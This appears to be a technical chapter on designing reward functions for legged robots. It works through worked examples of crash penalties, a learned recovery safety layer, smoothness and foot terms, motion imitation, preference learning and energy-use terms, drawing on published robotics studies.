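### The accident rate implied by a reward

Even when falling doesn't pay, risking a fall may. Take a reward of 1 for success, −10 for a crash and 0 for not trying. If an attempt crashes with probability $p$ and otherwise succeeds, its expected reward is

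$$(1-p)\times 1 - 10p = 1 - 11p$$

With a penalty ten times the size of the reward, the expected reward for trying is positive whenever the crash probability $p$ is below 1 in 11, so trying is still worthwhile at a crash rate of 9%. To make trying worthwhile only below 1 crash in 10,000 attempts, the designer would need a penalty 9,999 times the size of the reward.

A penalty for idleness raises the acceptable risk further. If the robot loses 1 point for not trying, the break-even risk doubles from 1 in 11 to 2 in 11. One example is the penalty for standing idle set by He and colleagues, which has a weight of 20.

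In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) made this calculation one of eight sanity checks for reward functions. They applied the checks to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. They suspected the same flaws are widespread in other fields.

The six-term reward for the A1 does not fare well under this check either. Under it, the 15 kg robot earns 1.26 points a second for standing still and about 1.92 for walking with a slight bob. With the 2-second horizon that a discount of 0.99 gives at 50 decisions a second, standing is worth 2.52 points. If the robot falls $\lambda$ times a second on average, and each fall costs $P$ points and ends the episode, walking is worth

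$$\frac{1.92 - \lambda P}{0.5 + \lambda}$$

The 0.5 is the rate per second at which discounting shrinks future reward. Walking beats standing when $\lambda < 0.66/(2.52 + P)$, which gives these limits:

| Penalty for a fall, on top of termination | Walking pays if falls are rarer than |
|---|---|
| 0 | one every 4 seconds |
| 10 | one every 19 seconds |
| 100 | one every 2.6 minutes |
| 2,373 | one an hour |

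The trained robot will usually fall less often than this, because falling less raises its return if nothing else gets worse. But a more cautious robot is usually slower, and the size of the penalty determines how much speed it gives up. With a fall penalty of 10, avoiding one fall a minute gains the robot 0.23 points a second. It loses about that much by slowing from 1 m/s to 0.7 m/s, so training would not slow it further to prevent those falls.

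He and colleagues measured this trade-off by changing the weight on speed for the Go1. They tested the policies in simulation on courses with eight obstacles, packed more tightly than in most of the training. Despite the 100-point penalty, 21.7% of runs ended in a collision at the normal weight, 26.1% at double the weight and 15.5% at half. Halving the weight also lowered the average speed of successful runs from 2.39 to 2.04 m/s.

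### Rare and severe harm

If a robot knocks someone down the stairs in 1 of 10,000 episodes and the penalty is 100 points, the expected penalty is 0.01 points per episode. Scuffing a foot in every episode, with a penalty of 0.01 points each time, lowers the average return by the same amount, so training treats the two as equally bad. Training would also favour a change of gait that added 0.02 points per episode, even if it doubled the number of people knocked down.

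The policy also gets few chances to learn from a rare event. Rudin and colleagues trained for 147 million steps, which correspond to about 147,000 episodes of 20 seconds. An event that happens once in 10,000 episodes would occur about 15 times in that run, or once every 100 updates. The other updates would have no data on the event and could reinforce whatever behaviour leads to it.

Raising the penalty to a million points would increase the expected penalty to 100 points per episode, but the event would be no more frequent in training. When it did occur, the penalty would outweigh everything else in that update. The designer can instead start many simulated episodes at the top of the stairs with a person in the way. This trains the policy on the dangerous situation more often, but it only covers dangers the designer has thought of.

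It also helps to look at the worst episodes separately. A rare unsafe event that lowers the average reward by 0.01 points across all episodes can lower it by 1 point across the worst 1 in 100. Training can instead enforce a limit on how often the event occurs, which removes the need to choose a penalty for it.

Whichever method the designer uses to discourage an unsafe event, the average return can't show that it worked. To be 95% confident that the event happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, the designer would need about 30,000 episodes in a row without it. At 20 seconds per episode, that is about a week of continuous walking.

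### A second controller for emergencies

None of these penalties operates on the physical robot, so He and colleagues gave the Go1 a safeguard that does. The main policy, called the agile policy, makes the robot run towards the goal while a separate network estimates the danger. When the estimate gets too high, a recovery policy takes control of the legs until the danger has passed.

The danger network receives the robot's velocity and turning rates, the position of the goal, and the distances to obstacles along 11 lines that fan out over 90 degrees ahead. It learned from 200,000 simulated episodes of the agile policy. Its target value is, apart from a very slight discount,

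$$V(s) = \max\{\zeta(s),\ \min\{l(s),\ V(s')\}\}$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. The collision signal $\zeta$ is 1 during a collision and −1 otherwise. The goal signal $l$ is negative within 0.5 m of the goal and rises towards 1 far from it.

If a run ends 0.25 m from the goal, where $l$ is −0.6, $V$ is also −0.6 there. One step earlier, the minimum takes the lower of that step's goal signal and −0.6, and the maximum leaves the result unchanged because there is no collision. $V$ is therefore negative at every step back to the start of the run. If the robot collides on the way, $V$ is 1 at the collision and positive at every step before it. $V$ is also positive throughout if the robot never reaches the goal.

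A negative value therefore means that the agile policy will reach the goal without a collision. The calculation does not sum rewards, so speed cannot compensate for a crash.

The recovery policy takes over when the estimate reaches −0.05. The robot then searches for the forward, sideways and turning speeds that would bring it closest to its goal over the next 0.05 seconds while keeping the estimate below −0.05, and the recovery policy tracks these speeds. He and colleagues trained this policy in 2-second episodes that began with the robot moving at up to 5.5 m/s and its body tilted by up to 30 degrees, so it regularly encountered dangerous states.

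The system was compared with three alternatives: the agile policy alone, a policy trained under a collision constraint using a Lagrange multiplier, and that constrained policy with the recovery layer added. Each figure is the average over three training runs, each tested for 10,000 episodes.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
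| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Agile policy with recovery layer | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Constrained policy | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| Constrained policy with recovery layer | 70.5% | 2.8% | 26.7% | 1.22 m/s |

The recovery layer cut the agile policy's collisions by about three quarters, but the robot reached its goal about as often as before, because most of the runs that would have ended in a collision timed out instead. He and colleagues attribute many of these timeouts to obstacles so dense that the robot gets trapped in front of them. Timing out is better than colliding if being stuck is harmless, as it usually is in a corridor.

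Much of the benefit came from changing the collision signal used to train the network. A signal that jumps from −1 to 1 on impact gave poor warnings, so He and colleagues relabelled the last ten steps of each collision with values that rise gradually from −0.8 to 1. Without this change, 14.7% of runs ended in a collision instead of 5.7%. The threshold mattered much less, as the collision rate stayed between 4.3% and 5.8% for thresholds from −0.1 to −0.001.

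In theory, a negative value guarantees a safe arrival if the value is exact, the robot's current state and action fully determine its next state, and the collision signal changes smoothly. In practice, the trained network only approximates the value, as the relabelling does the smoothness. The safeguard also relies on the recovery policy following its commands closely. In the simulated tests, 5.7% of runs still ended in a collision, so the layer reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

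The danger network can miss rare harm too. It learns by minimising its average squared error, so when it cannot distinguish between situations, its best estimate is the average of their outcomes. If 9,999 of them end at −0.6 and one ends in a collision, the estimate remains at about −0.6, far below the threshold.

The network also misses dangers that it cannot sense or has not learned to predict. It was trained with stationary obstacles, so something moving faster than the recovery policy can move the robot may hit it. The network cannot sense obstacles beside or behind the robot. It predicts whether the robot will collide, but not how hard, and it does not predict falls on open ground or overloaded motors.

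On the physical Go1, the system succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 runs in each of two indoor areas and one outdoor area. The only collision in the dim corridor involved an object that the vision network had missed. Ten runs are too few to establish a low accident rate, since even ten without a collision are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

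## Writing the reward for preferred motion

A robot can track its commanded speed accurately, without falling or colliding with anything, and still move in an unacceptable way. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated A1 with a reward for speed and turning rate alone. Commanded to move at 0.8 m/s, it averaged 0.82 m/s by vibrating its legs at high speed and striking the ground hard with its feet. The team considered the policy too violent to run on the physical robot.

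Milder faults matter too. Stamping is loud and wears out gearboxes, and a dragging foot catches on carpet edges. A robot that weaves is hard to pass in a corridor because people can't tell which side it will take. The speed terms barely penalize weaving. Under its six-term reward, the 15 kg A1 loses only 0.11 of its 2.00 points a second for drifting left and right at 0.2 m/s.

A designer can correct such faults by writing a reward term for each one, giving the robot a recording to copy, training a second network to recognise natural movement, or having people judge the robot's movements.

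### Penalising abrupt changes of target

The usual remedy for vibration is a penalty on changes in the policy's output. If $a_t$ is the list of joint targets at step $t$, the penalties on its first and second differences are

$$-w_1\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -w_2\lVert a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2}\rVert^2$$

One term grows with the speed at which the targets move, and a second grows with how abruptly that speed changes. *SSR* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, gives them weights of 0.12 and 0.06, respectively, after dividing each term's sum by the number of joints.

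Suppose one joint's target rises steadily by 0.1 radians per step, as in a quick swing of the leg. The squared first difference is 0.01 and the second difference is zero. If the target instead flips back and forth by 0.1 radians, the squared first difference is still 0.01, but the second difference is 0.2, which gives 0.04 when squared. A penalty on the first difference alone is therefore the same for a useful swing and a vibration. With both penalties at the weights from *SSR*, the total penalty for the vibration is three times that for the swing.

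Both penalties also slow the robot's reactions. If a shove requires a joint's target to move by 0.3 radians, moving it in a single step lowers the reward by 0.022 points at those weights, before the division by the number of joints. Moving it in three steps of 0.1 radians lowers the reward by only 0.005 points, but the target arrives 0.04 seconds later. Too large a weight can keep the robot from learning the task. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) warns that a robot that should learn to jump may learn to stand still instead. Its two-legged robot therefore also uses a filter that removes changes faster than 4 hertz from the policy's output, so that the smoothness weight can stay lower. The penalty is still needed because the robot's body can oscillate even when its targets change smoothly.

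Penalizing the second difference appears to help in practice. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on flat ground. Adding the second-difference penalty to the first-difference penalty roughly halved the average rate at which the leg targets changed, and cut the rate for the upper-body targets by 62%. But they also argue that weights tuned on flat ground fail on rough ground, where the speed-tracking terms come to outweigh a fixed penalty. A single weight for the whole body is also a poor compromise, since the legs have to react to bumps while the upper body should keep a camera or a load steady.

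Much of the vibration comes from a policy that overreacts to its inputs. If a joint's target changes ten times as much as the measured angle, sensor noise of 0.01 radians moves the target by 0.1 radians. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) penalises this sensitivity directly, using the sum of the squared derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The training algorithm calculates this penalty from the network itself instead of including it in the reward, so the policy doesn't have to discover smooth movements by chance before it can learn from them.

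Xie and colleagues used the same penalty weight in all their experiments, including walking and backflips, which reduces tuning. With a standard network, however, each training update took about 1.5 times as long. *DAMP* (2026) trains a humanoid with a related penalty on how sensitive the probability of each action is. In the G1 comparison, a penalty of this type did no better than the two difference terms. With the penalty, the upper body was about equally smooth, but the leg targets changed 48% faster.

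Smoothing can also save energy. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues penalized the policy's sensitivity and changes in its output, which reduced a physical drone's power consumption by almost 80%.

### Telling the feet what to do

Smooth targets can still produce a shuffle, so designers add terms for the feet. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a humanoid with this penalty on foot clearance:

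$$-2\sum_i \lvert h_i - h^*\rvert\,\lVert \dot p_{i,xy}\rVert$$

Here $h_i$ is the height of foot $i$, $h^*$ is its target height, and $\dot p_{i,xy}$ is its horizontal velocity. A planted foot incurs no penalty because it isn't moving. If the target height is 0.1 m, the penalty is 0.2 points per step for a foot that slides along the floor at 1 m/s and zero for a foot that travels at the target height.

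The penalty is tuned to a particular terrain. To climb a step of 0.2 m, a foot might have to rise 0.25 m above the floor. If the simulator measures height from that floor, the foot is then 0.15 m above its target and is penalized more than if it had dragged. A higher target would fix this, but the robot would then waste energy by lifting its feet too high on flat ground.

*Architecture Is All You Need* (2025) applies its clearance penalty only while a foot is off the ground. This penalty misses a foot that drags along the floor, so the reward also needs a penalty on sliding during contact, usually the squared horizontal speed of each foot that touches the ground. The reward needs another term to discourage stamping. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* subtracts 0.001 points per newton of force at touchdown, so a landing at 500 newtons loses half a point.

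Rapid, shallow steps call for a term on time in the air. The hand-written reward that Escontrela and colleagues tested includes

$$\sum_i \mathbb{1}_{\text{swing},i}\; t_{\text{swing},i}$$

where $t_{\text{swing},i}$ is the time since foot $i$ left the ground. The reward per time step rises as the swing goes on, so its total grows with the square of the swing's length. One swing of 0.4 seconds earns four times as much as four swings of 0.1 seconds. Nothing in the formula stops the robot from holding one foot up indefinitely, however.

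Recent rewards for humanoids limit this incentive in different ways. *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026) rewards a foot only while its air time is between a minimum and a maximum. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) bases its reward on the shorter of two times: how long one foot has been on the ground and how long the other has been in the air. Hopping on one leg therefore earns little, because each contact is brief. When a foot lands, *SSR* subtracts 2 points for each second beyond 0.4 that it spent in the air. A foot that never lands avoids this penalty, so other reward terms have to make the robot lower it.

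The designer can also prescribe the whole stepping rhythm. In *Architecture Is All You Need*, a clock schedules each foot to be on the ground for 55% of the step cycle, and the robot earns reward whenever its foot contact matches the schedule. If the feet are half a cycle apart, both are on the ground for 10% of the cycle. This reliably produces a walk, but rules out any gait that would suit another speed better. A designer can instead impose such rules as constraints, or let a gait emerge from a penalty on energy use.

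### Copying a recording step by step

Writing out every feature of a good step is laborious, and a recording contains all of them at once. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, trained simulated characters to follow recorded human motion. At every time step, the reward compares the character with the corresponding frame of the recording:

$$r^I = 0.65\,r^p + 0.1\,r^v + 0.15\,r^e + 0.1\,r^c$$

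The four parts score the joint angles, the joint speeds, the positions of the hands and feet, and the centre of mass. Each is an exponential of a negative squared error, like the bounded score for speed. For example, the joint-angle part is $r^p = \exp(-2\sum_j e_j^2)$, where $e_j$ is the angular error of joint $j$ in radians.

The designer still has to weigh imitation against the task. Peng and colleagues weighted imitation at 0.7 and the task at 0.3. At these weights, a knee 0.5 radians away from the recording lowers the total reward by 0.18 through the joint-angle part alone, so the deviation is worthwhile only if it raises the task score, which runs from 0 to 1, by at least 0.6.

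Two experiments measured the effect of each half of the reward. The character had to hit a target with a spinning kick in one and with a thrown ball in the other. The table shows the share of 100 trials that succeeded.

| Reward used in training | Kick | Throw |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and task | 99% | 75% |
| Imitation only | 19% | 5% |
| Task only | 55% | 93% |

For the throw, imitation lowered the success rate from 93% to 75%. But the policy trained without imitation satisfied the task reward by running to the target with the ball in its hand instead of throwing it. For the kick, imitation improved task performance, presumably because a policy that starts from random movements is unlikely to find a spinning kick.

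A high imitation score doesn't guarantee the right motion either. Peng and colleagues normally started each episode at a random point in the recording, so the character sometimes began in mid-air. When every backflip episode started from the same standing pose, the policy learned a small backward hop instead of a flip. Its average return was 0.73, compared with 0.79 for a policy that did the full flip.

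A motion recorded from one body can still serve as a reference for a different body if the policy trains on the new one. Peng and colleagues copied the joint angles of human recordings onto a model of Atlas, a humanoid robot with almost four times the mass of their simulated human. New policies trained on Atlas scored 0.99 for walking and 0.85 for running, out of a maximum of 1. The running policy trained on the human model scored 0.01 on Atlas without retraining. The change of body lowered the spinning kick's score more, from 0.75 on the human model to 0.48 on Atlas.

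Atlas learned to climb stairs from a recording of walking on flat ground, but its gait was awkward, which Peng and colleagues suspect was partly because the recording was unsuitable. The recording also advances at a fixed rate, so if a shove delays a step, the robot loses imitation reward until it catches up, even if slowing down was sensible.

All of these results come from simulation. Xie and colleagues note that, for robots, designers often add terms that penalize jitter and hard impacts to this type of reward, so using a recording doesn't remove the need for hand-written penalties.

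The reference motion can also be generated from a formula instead of recorded. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses sine waves to generate reference angles for a physical humanoid's hips and knees, with a cycle of 0.8 seconds for walking and 0.4 seconds for running. This avoids the mismatch between recorded human motion and the robot's body, but the designer has to decide what a good stride looks like.

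### A network that recognises recorded motion

An adversarial motion prior keeps the recordings but drops the timetable. A second network, the discriminator, receives two consecutive states of a robot, such as its joint angles and speeds. Training pushes its output $D$ towards 1 if the pair comes from a recording and towards −1 if it comes from the policy. The policy then earns the style reward

$$r^s = \max\big[0,\ 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\big]$$

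A movement receives a reward of 1 if the discriminator scores it at 1, 0.75 if the score is 0, and 0 if the score is −1. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to detect subtler differences between the robot's movements and the recorded ones, so the two networks train together. Because the reward depends only on short transitions, the robot can combine recorded movements in any order and at any time.

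Escontrela and colleagues used 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning. They mapped the movements onto the A1's joints and weighted the style reward 0.65 and the task reward 0.35. They compared this combined reward with the task reward alone and with a hand-written reward based on the one from Rudin and colleagues, which had 13 style terms. Cost of transport here is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed.

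| Commanded speed (m/s) | Actual speed: prior | Actual speed: hand-written | Actual speed: task only | Cost of transport: prior | Cost of transport: hand-written | Cost of transport: task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.61 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

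The policy trained on speed alone tracked its commands most accurately and used by far the most energy. Based on the energy use measured at 0.8 m/s, the 15 kg robot would need about 940 watts of mechanical power with the task-only reward, 161 with the hand-written terms and 109 with the prior.

The robot trained with the prior had a cost of transport 21% to 32% lower than the one trained with the hand-written reward, which Escontrela and colleagues attribute to the efficient gaits that dogs have evolved. The experiment doesn't establish that explanation, because it tested only one set of hand-written weights, and a heavier torque penalty might have reduced the difference. The robot with the prior also walked 4% to 10% slower than commanded, so the style reward did reduce task performance somewhat.

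The prior replaces many small weights with one major choice about how much style should count. *SSR* gives its style reward a weight of 0.2, compared with 1.0 for walking. Wu and colleagues limit style to 0.06 points per step for ordinary walking but allow 0.18 for goose-stepping, where the straight leg is the goal. These figures aren't directly comparable between papers because the task rewards differ in size.

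Wu and colleagues dropped the prior for running and jumping. They argue that human recordings contain too few explosive movements, so the discriminator would penalise the large leg motions that a jump requires. The argument is plausible but untested. Without the prior, their humanoid succeeded in an estimated 96% of running trials and 83% of jumping trials, but the paper gives no figures for the same gaits with it.

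The limits of borrowed motion are clearer in a robot with an unusual body. In *Learning to Walk in Costume*, Flores Alvarez, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) trained Cosmo, a 25 kg humanoid built to look like a film character, with a 4 kg head and wide decorative shells over its feet. When they converted recordings of human walking to Cosmo's joints, the foot shells passed through each other. The recordings also covered only a few fixed speeds and contained no information about the robot's dynamics.

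The team therefore added recordings of Cosmo itself, walking under a conventional controller. Without them, the policy took quick, ineffective steps and hardly lifted its feet. Without a recording of standing, it almost jumped when it started to walk. The reward still needed hand-written terms for the feet. When Flores Alvarez and colleagues removed either the foot-height or the stumble term, the robot stepped faster and hit the ground with spikes of force. So a prior doesn't always substitute for a complex reward, despite the title of the 2022 paper.

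Raising the weight on style from 0.4 to 0.9 lowered the average safety score from 0.72 to 0.68, but each score had a spread of about 0.11, so the reported trade-off between style and safety may be noise.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Experience-Learning Inspired Two-Step Reward Method for Efficient Legged Locomotion Learning*, used the robot's own motion as the reference instead of borrowing it from another source. They first trained a six-legged robot on flat ground with hand-written gait terms, because without them it often underused two of its legs. They then recorded 9.6 seconds of the resulting walk and used it as the prior for training on rough ground. They also applied the method to four-legged robots and ran a policy on a physical Go1.

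A recording of the robot's own walk necessarily fits its body. But the recording shows the robot on flat ground, so on stairs the style reward favours steps that are too low, and the task reward has to be large enough to outweigh it.

### Learning from choices and corrections

For some qualities, such as whether a robot's path is easy to anticipate, a designer may have neither a formula nor a recording. People can often recognise them anyway. In the standard method, a person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one, and a network learns a reward that agrees with such choices. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the person prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$ as

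$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total learned rewards of the two clips. Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

Suppose the learned reward for the 15 kg robot depends on two measurements, the average landing force in hundreds of newtons and the average sideways speed in m/s. Both learned weights $u$ start at zero. In clip $A$ the robot lands at 150 newtons and drifts at 0.2 m/s, so $x_A = (1.5,\ 0.2)$. In clip $B$ it lands at 300 newtons and drifts at 0.1 m/s, so $x_B = (3.0,\ 0.1)$. The person prefers $A$, and training changes the weights by

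$$\Delta u = \eta\,(1-P)\,(x_A - x_B)$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.4 and $P$ at 0.5, the new weights are −0.3 for landing force and +0.02 for sideways speed. The model now gives $A$ a 61% chance of winning the same comparison.

The update correctly penalises hard landings, but it also adds a small reward for drifting, because the robot that landed more softly happened to drift more. Further comparisons have to separate the two effects. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues needed about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

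A designer who adds the learned reward to a task reward has to set its offset and weight. Comparisons between clips of equal length show only differences in total reward. Subtracting 0.1 points from every time step would therefore leave all the predicted choices unchanged, but it could teach the robot to fall on purpose to end the episode early. The scale is also arbitrary, because it reflects how consistently people chose rather than how much speed they would give up for a softer step.

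A person can also correct a robot arm by pushing it. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat a push as evidence about what the person wants. The arm compares its planned path with the path after the push and updates its weights by

$$\Delta u = \eta\,(x_{\text{pushed}} - x_{\text{planned}})$$

This update resembles the one made when a person prefers the pushed path in a comparison. If someone pushes an arm carrying a cup from 0.5 m above a table down to 0.2 m, a learning rate of 1 changes the weight on height by −0.3. The arm then plans a lower path for the rest of the task. If the push also tilts the cup, the weight on tilt changes too, even if the person didn't intend it. The method suits a slow arm with a planner better than a walking robot, because nobody can safely guide a robot's legs in mid-stride.

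Choices and corrections both use the robot's own movements, so the reward isn't based on the proportions of a dog or a human. It can still fail on new terrain. For example, a reward learned from clips on flat floors may penalise the high steps that stairs require, because nobody compared ways of climbing them. People also judge only what they can see or feel. Two movements can look equally smooth even though one overheats a motor, and a policy can learn movements that mislead the person judging it.

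## Writing the reward for low energy use

A walking robot uses battery energy to do mechanical work, to run its electronics, and as heat lost in the motor windings. The motors do mechanical work when they move the joints, for example to push the body upwards. The mechanical power at a joint is torque times joint speed, so a motor that exerts 10 newton-metres while its joint turns at 5 radians per second delivers 50 watts. Torque also requires current, which heats the copper windings whether or not the joint moves. The computer and motor controllers draw power whenever the robot is on.

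Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, measured all three on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot of 16.2 kg. With the motors at 25 °C, its power draw in watts is

$$P = 43.9 + 0.494\sum_j r_j\,\tau_j^2 + \sum_j \tau_j\,\dot q_j$$

The constant is the power drawn by the electronics, the middle term is the heat produced in the motor windings, and the last term is the mechanical power. The factor $r_j$ is 1 for the hip and thigh joints and 0.27 for the calf joints, where an extra gear stage lets the motors produce the same joint torque with less current. Copper's resistance rises with temperature, so at 75 °C the same torques produce 20% more heat.

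### What the usual formulas measure

If the 15 kg robot held a motionless crouch with 10 newton-metres at each of its 12 joints, its mechanical power would be zero. With the Go2's coefficients, however, the eight hip and thigh motors would give off 395 watts of heat and the four calf motors 54 watts. Including the electronics, the robot would draw 493 watts. A real crouch would need less torque at most joints, since each leg carries only about 37 newtons, but even half the torque would produce 112 watts of heat.

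Reward functions rarely include the full power formula. The table shows the values that five common substitutes give for this crouch and for a second case, in which one motor drives its joint at 50 watts while another brakes at 50 watts, each exerting 10 newton-metres of torque.

| Formula | What it measures | Crouch | Driving and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sum\tau\dot q$ | Net mechanical power | 0 W | 0 W |
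| $\sum\max(\tau\dot q, 0)$ | Mechanical power without credit for braking | 0 W | 50 W |
| $\sum\lvert\tau\dot q\rvert$ | Mechanical power with braking as a cost | 0 W | 100 W |
| $\sum\lvert\tau\rvert$ | Roughly, total motor current | 120 N·m | 20 N·m |
| $\sum\tau^2$ | Winding heat, up to a constant | 1,200 (N·m)² | 200 (N·m)² |

The right choice among the first three formulas depends on the robot's electronics. On the Go2, braking returns energy to the shared supply, so the net sum is correct. Other robots turn that energy into waste heat, and the second formula fits them better. The third overstates the energy used in braking on both kinds of robot, but it discourages legs from working against each other.

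All three measures omit the energy used to hold the crouch. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025), which mainly proposes a way to keep energy saving from interfering with the task during training updates, uses summed torque for this reason. But summed torque treats 12 newton-metres at one joint the same as 1 newton-metre at each of 12 joints, although with identical motors the single joint produces 12 times as much heat as the 12 joints combined. Squared torque accounts for this difference in heat but omits mechanical work, such as the 29 joules needed to lift the 15 kg robot up a 0.2 m step.

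A better estimate adds mechanical power and winding heat, as *Kinodynamic Model Predictive Control for Energy Efficient Locomotion of Legged Robots* (2025) does. *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also includes two kinds of friction, one proportional to joint speed and one to its square, and a correction for joints that move at the same time. The designer has to measure the coefficients for these terms on the robot, which may be why many rewards use only torque times speed. *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface* (2026) includes only mechanical power in the reward's power term, and counts losses in the gears, motors, windings and drivers only when analysing the trained policy. Apart from a small penalty on squared torque, the reward does little to discourage those losses.

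### Power and energy per metre

Low power does not guarantee a long range. The cost of transport divides power by weight times speed:

$$\text{CoT} = \frac{P}{mgv}$$

The 15 kg robot weighs 147 newtons. If it draws 150 watts at 1 m/s, its cost of transport is 150/147, or 1.02. If it slows to 0.5 m/s and draws 100 watts, its cost of transport rises to 100/73.6, or 1.36, and it uses 200 joules per metre instead of 150. On a 400 watt-hour battery, the robot would walk for 4 hours at the slower speed instead of 2.7, but it would cover 7.2 km instead of 9.6.

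The cost of transport grows without limit as speed approaches zero, because the electronics and the loaded motors still draw power. At 60 watts and 0.01 m/s it is 41, and at a standstill it is infinite, however little power the robot draws. A designer therefore can't simply subtract it from the reward if the robot sometimes has to stand still.

Published figures also differ in which kinds of power they include. Most simulation studies use mechanical power alone, which leaves out the 44 watts drawn by the electronics and all the winding heat in the Go2's formula. Their values can therefore look very low compared with values measured at a battery.

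### Gaits that appear when energy costs reward

Horses walk, trot and gallop at different speeds, and each gait uses the least energy in its own range. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested whether a simulated A1 would develop similar gaits from an energy penalty, with no gait written into its reward. Their reward was

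$$r = -20\,\lvert v_x - v_x^*\rvert - v_y^2 - \omega_z^2 - 0.04\,\tau^\top\dot q + 20\,v_x^*$$

The last term is a bonus for every time step before the episode ends. It cancels the tracking penalty of a robot that stands still, so standing earns zero. A robot that walks at exactly the commanded speed earns the whole bonus minus 0.04 points per watt. At a commanded speed of 1 m/s, walking therefore earns more than standing if it takes less than 500 watts of mechanical power. Slowing down by 0.1 m/s loses 2 points, so it raises the reward only if it saves more than 50 watts. At these weights, the energy term mainly affects how the robot walks rather than whether it does. In training, the policy nevertheless learned to stand still before it learned to walk.

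The gait depended on the training terrain as well as the reward. Fu and colleagues used fractal terrain, which has random bumps of several sizes, so that the robot had to lift its feet without a separate reward for doing so. On flat ground, all 10 training runs produced unnatural, unstable gaits. On bumpy ground without the energy term, the robot tapped its feet at high frequency. Episodes also ended if the robot's body dropped below 0.28 m. This rule excludes low crouches, which the reward would barely penalize because a crouch requires torque but little mechanical power.

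A separate policy for each of three speeds produced three gaits. The table compares their energy use in simulation with that of a model-predictive controller, which plans each step using a model of the robot and was not optimised to save energy.

| Target speed | Gait that appeared | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, model-based | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk, one foot at a time | 30.7 | 87.0 | 65% |
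| 0.9 m/s | Trot, diagonal pairs | 41.2 | 77.2 | 47% |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, all feet nearly together | 90.7 | 93.9 | 3% |

Fu and colleagues report a 50% energy saving for walking, although their own figures give 65%. The same gaits appeared on a physical A1 robot, but the team recorded only its speeds and foot contacts, not its energy use. Their results therefore support the claimed savings only in simulation.

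A single policy trained at all speeds with the same reward learned to walk and trot but never to bounce. The team got one network to produce all three gaits by first training it to imitate the three separate policies.

### An energy term that adapts to speed

The single policy probably failed because the penalty weight was fixed at 0.04. If the energy figures in the table are in joules, the penalty is about 0.4 points per step at the lowest speed and 5.2 at the highest. A weight that suits running would then be too small to shape a slow walk.

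Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, replaced the penalty with a bounded score for energy per distance:

$$R_{en} = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_i \lvert\tau_i\rvert\,\lvert\dot q_i\rvert}{1000\,\lvert v_x\rvert + 500\,\lvert\omega_z\rvert}\right)$$

A robot scores 0.90 whether it uses 100 watts at 1 m/s or 50 watts at 0.5 m/s. The turning rate $\omega_z$ is in the denominator so that a robot turning on the spot also gets credit for its motion. The full reward adds this score, weighted by $\alpha$, to the speed-tracking reward, then multiplies the sum by a factor that shrinks with collisions, jerky targets and a tilted body. Energy saving alone did not produce acceptable movement on the Unitree Go1.

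With $\alpha$ at 1, one policy covered the whole range of speeds. On a physical Go1, it walked one foot at a time up to about 0.4 m/s, walked in diagonal pairs up to 1.1 m/s, and trotted at higher speeds. Above 1.7 m/s, all four feet briefly left the ground during the trot. The robot bounced at every speed when $\alpha$ was zero.

Liang and colleagues also trained policies with other weights. With a weight of 0.5, the simulated robot still used much more energy per metre than with a weight of 1. With a weight of 1.5, it stopped moving when told to go faster than 1.9 m/s. The bounded tracking score, which is almost flat far from the target, probably contributed to this. Setting an energy budget as a constraint is another way to limit consumption.

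The formula works poorly when the robot is told to stand still. At zero speed the denominator is zero, so any joint movement reduces the energy score to zero. If the robot instead creeps forward at 0.1 m/s on 20 watts, it scores 0.82 for energy and loses only 0.04 points for tracking. Adding a constant to the denominator would remove most of the incentive to creep. With 50 added, a standing robot whose joints use 5 watts would score 0.90 for energy.

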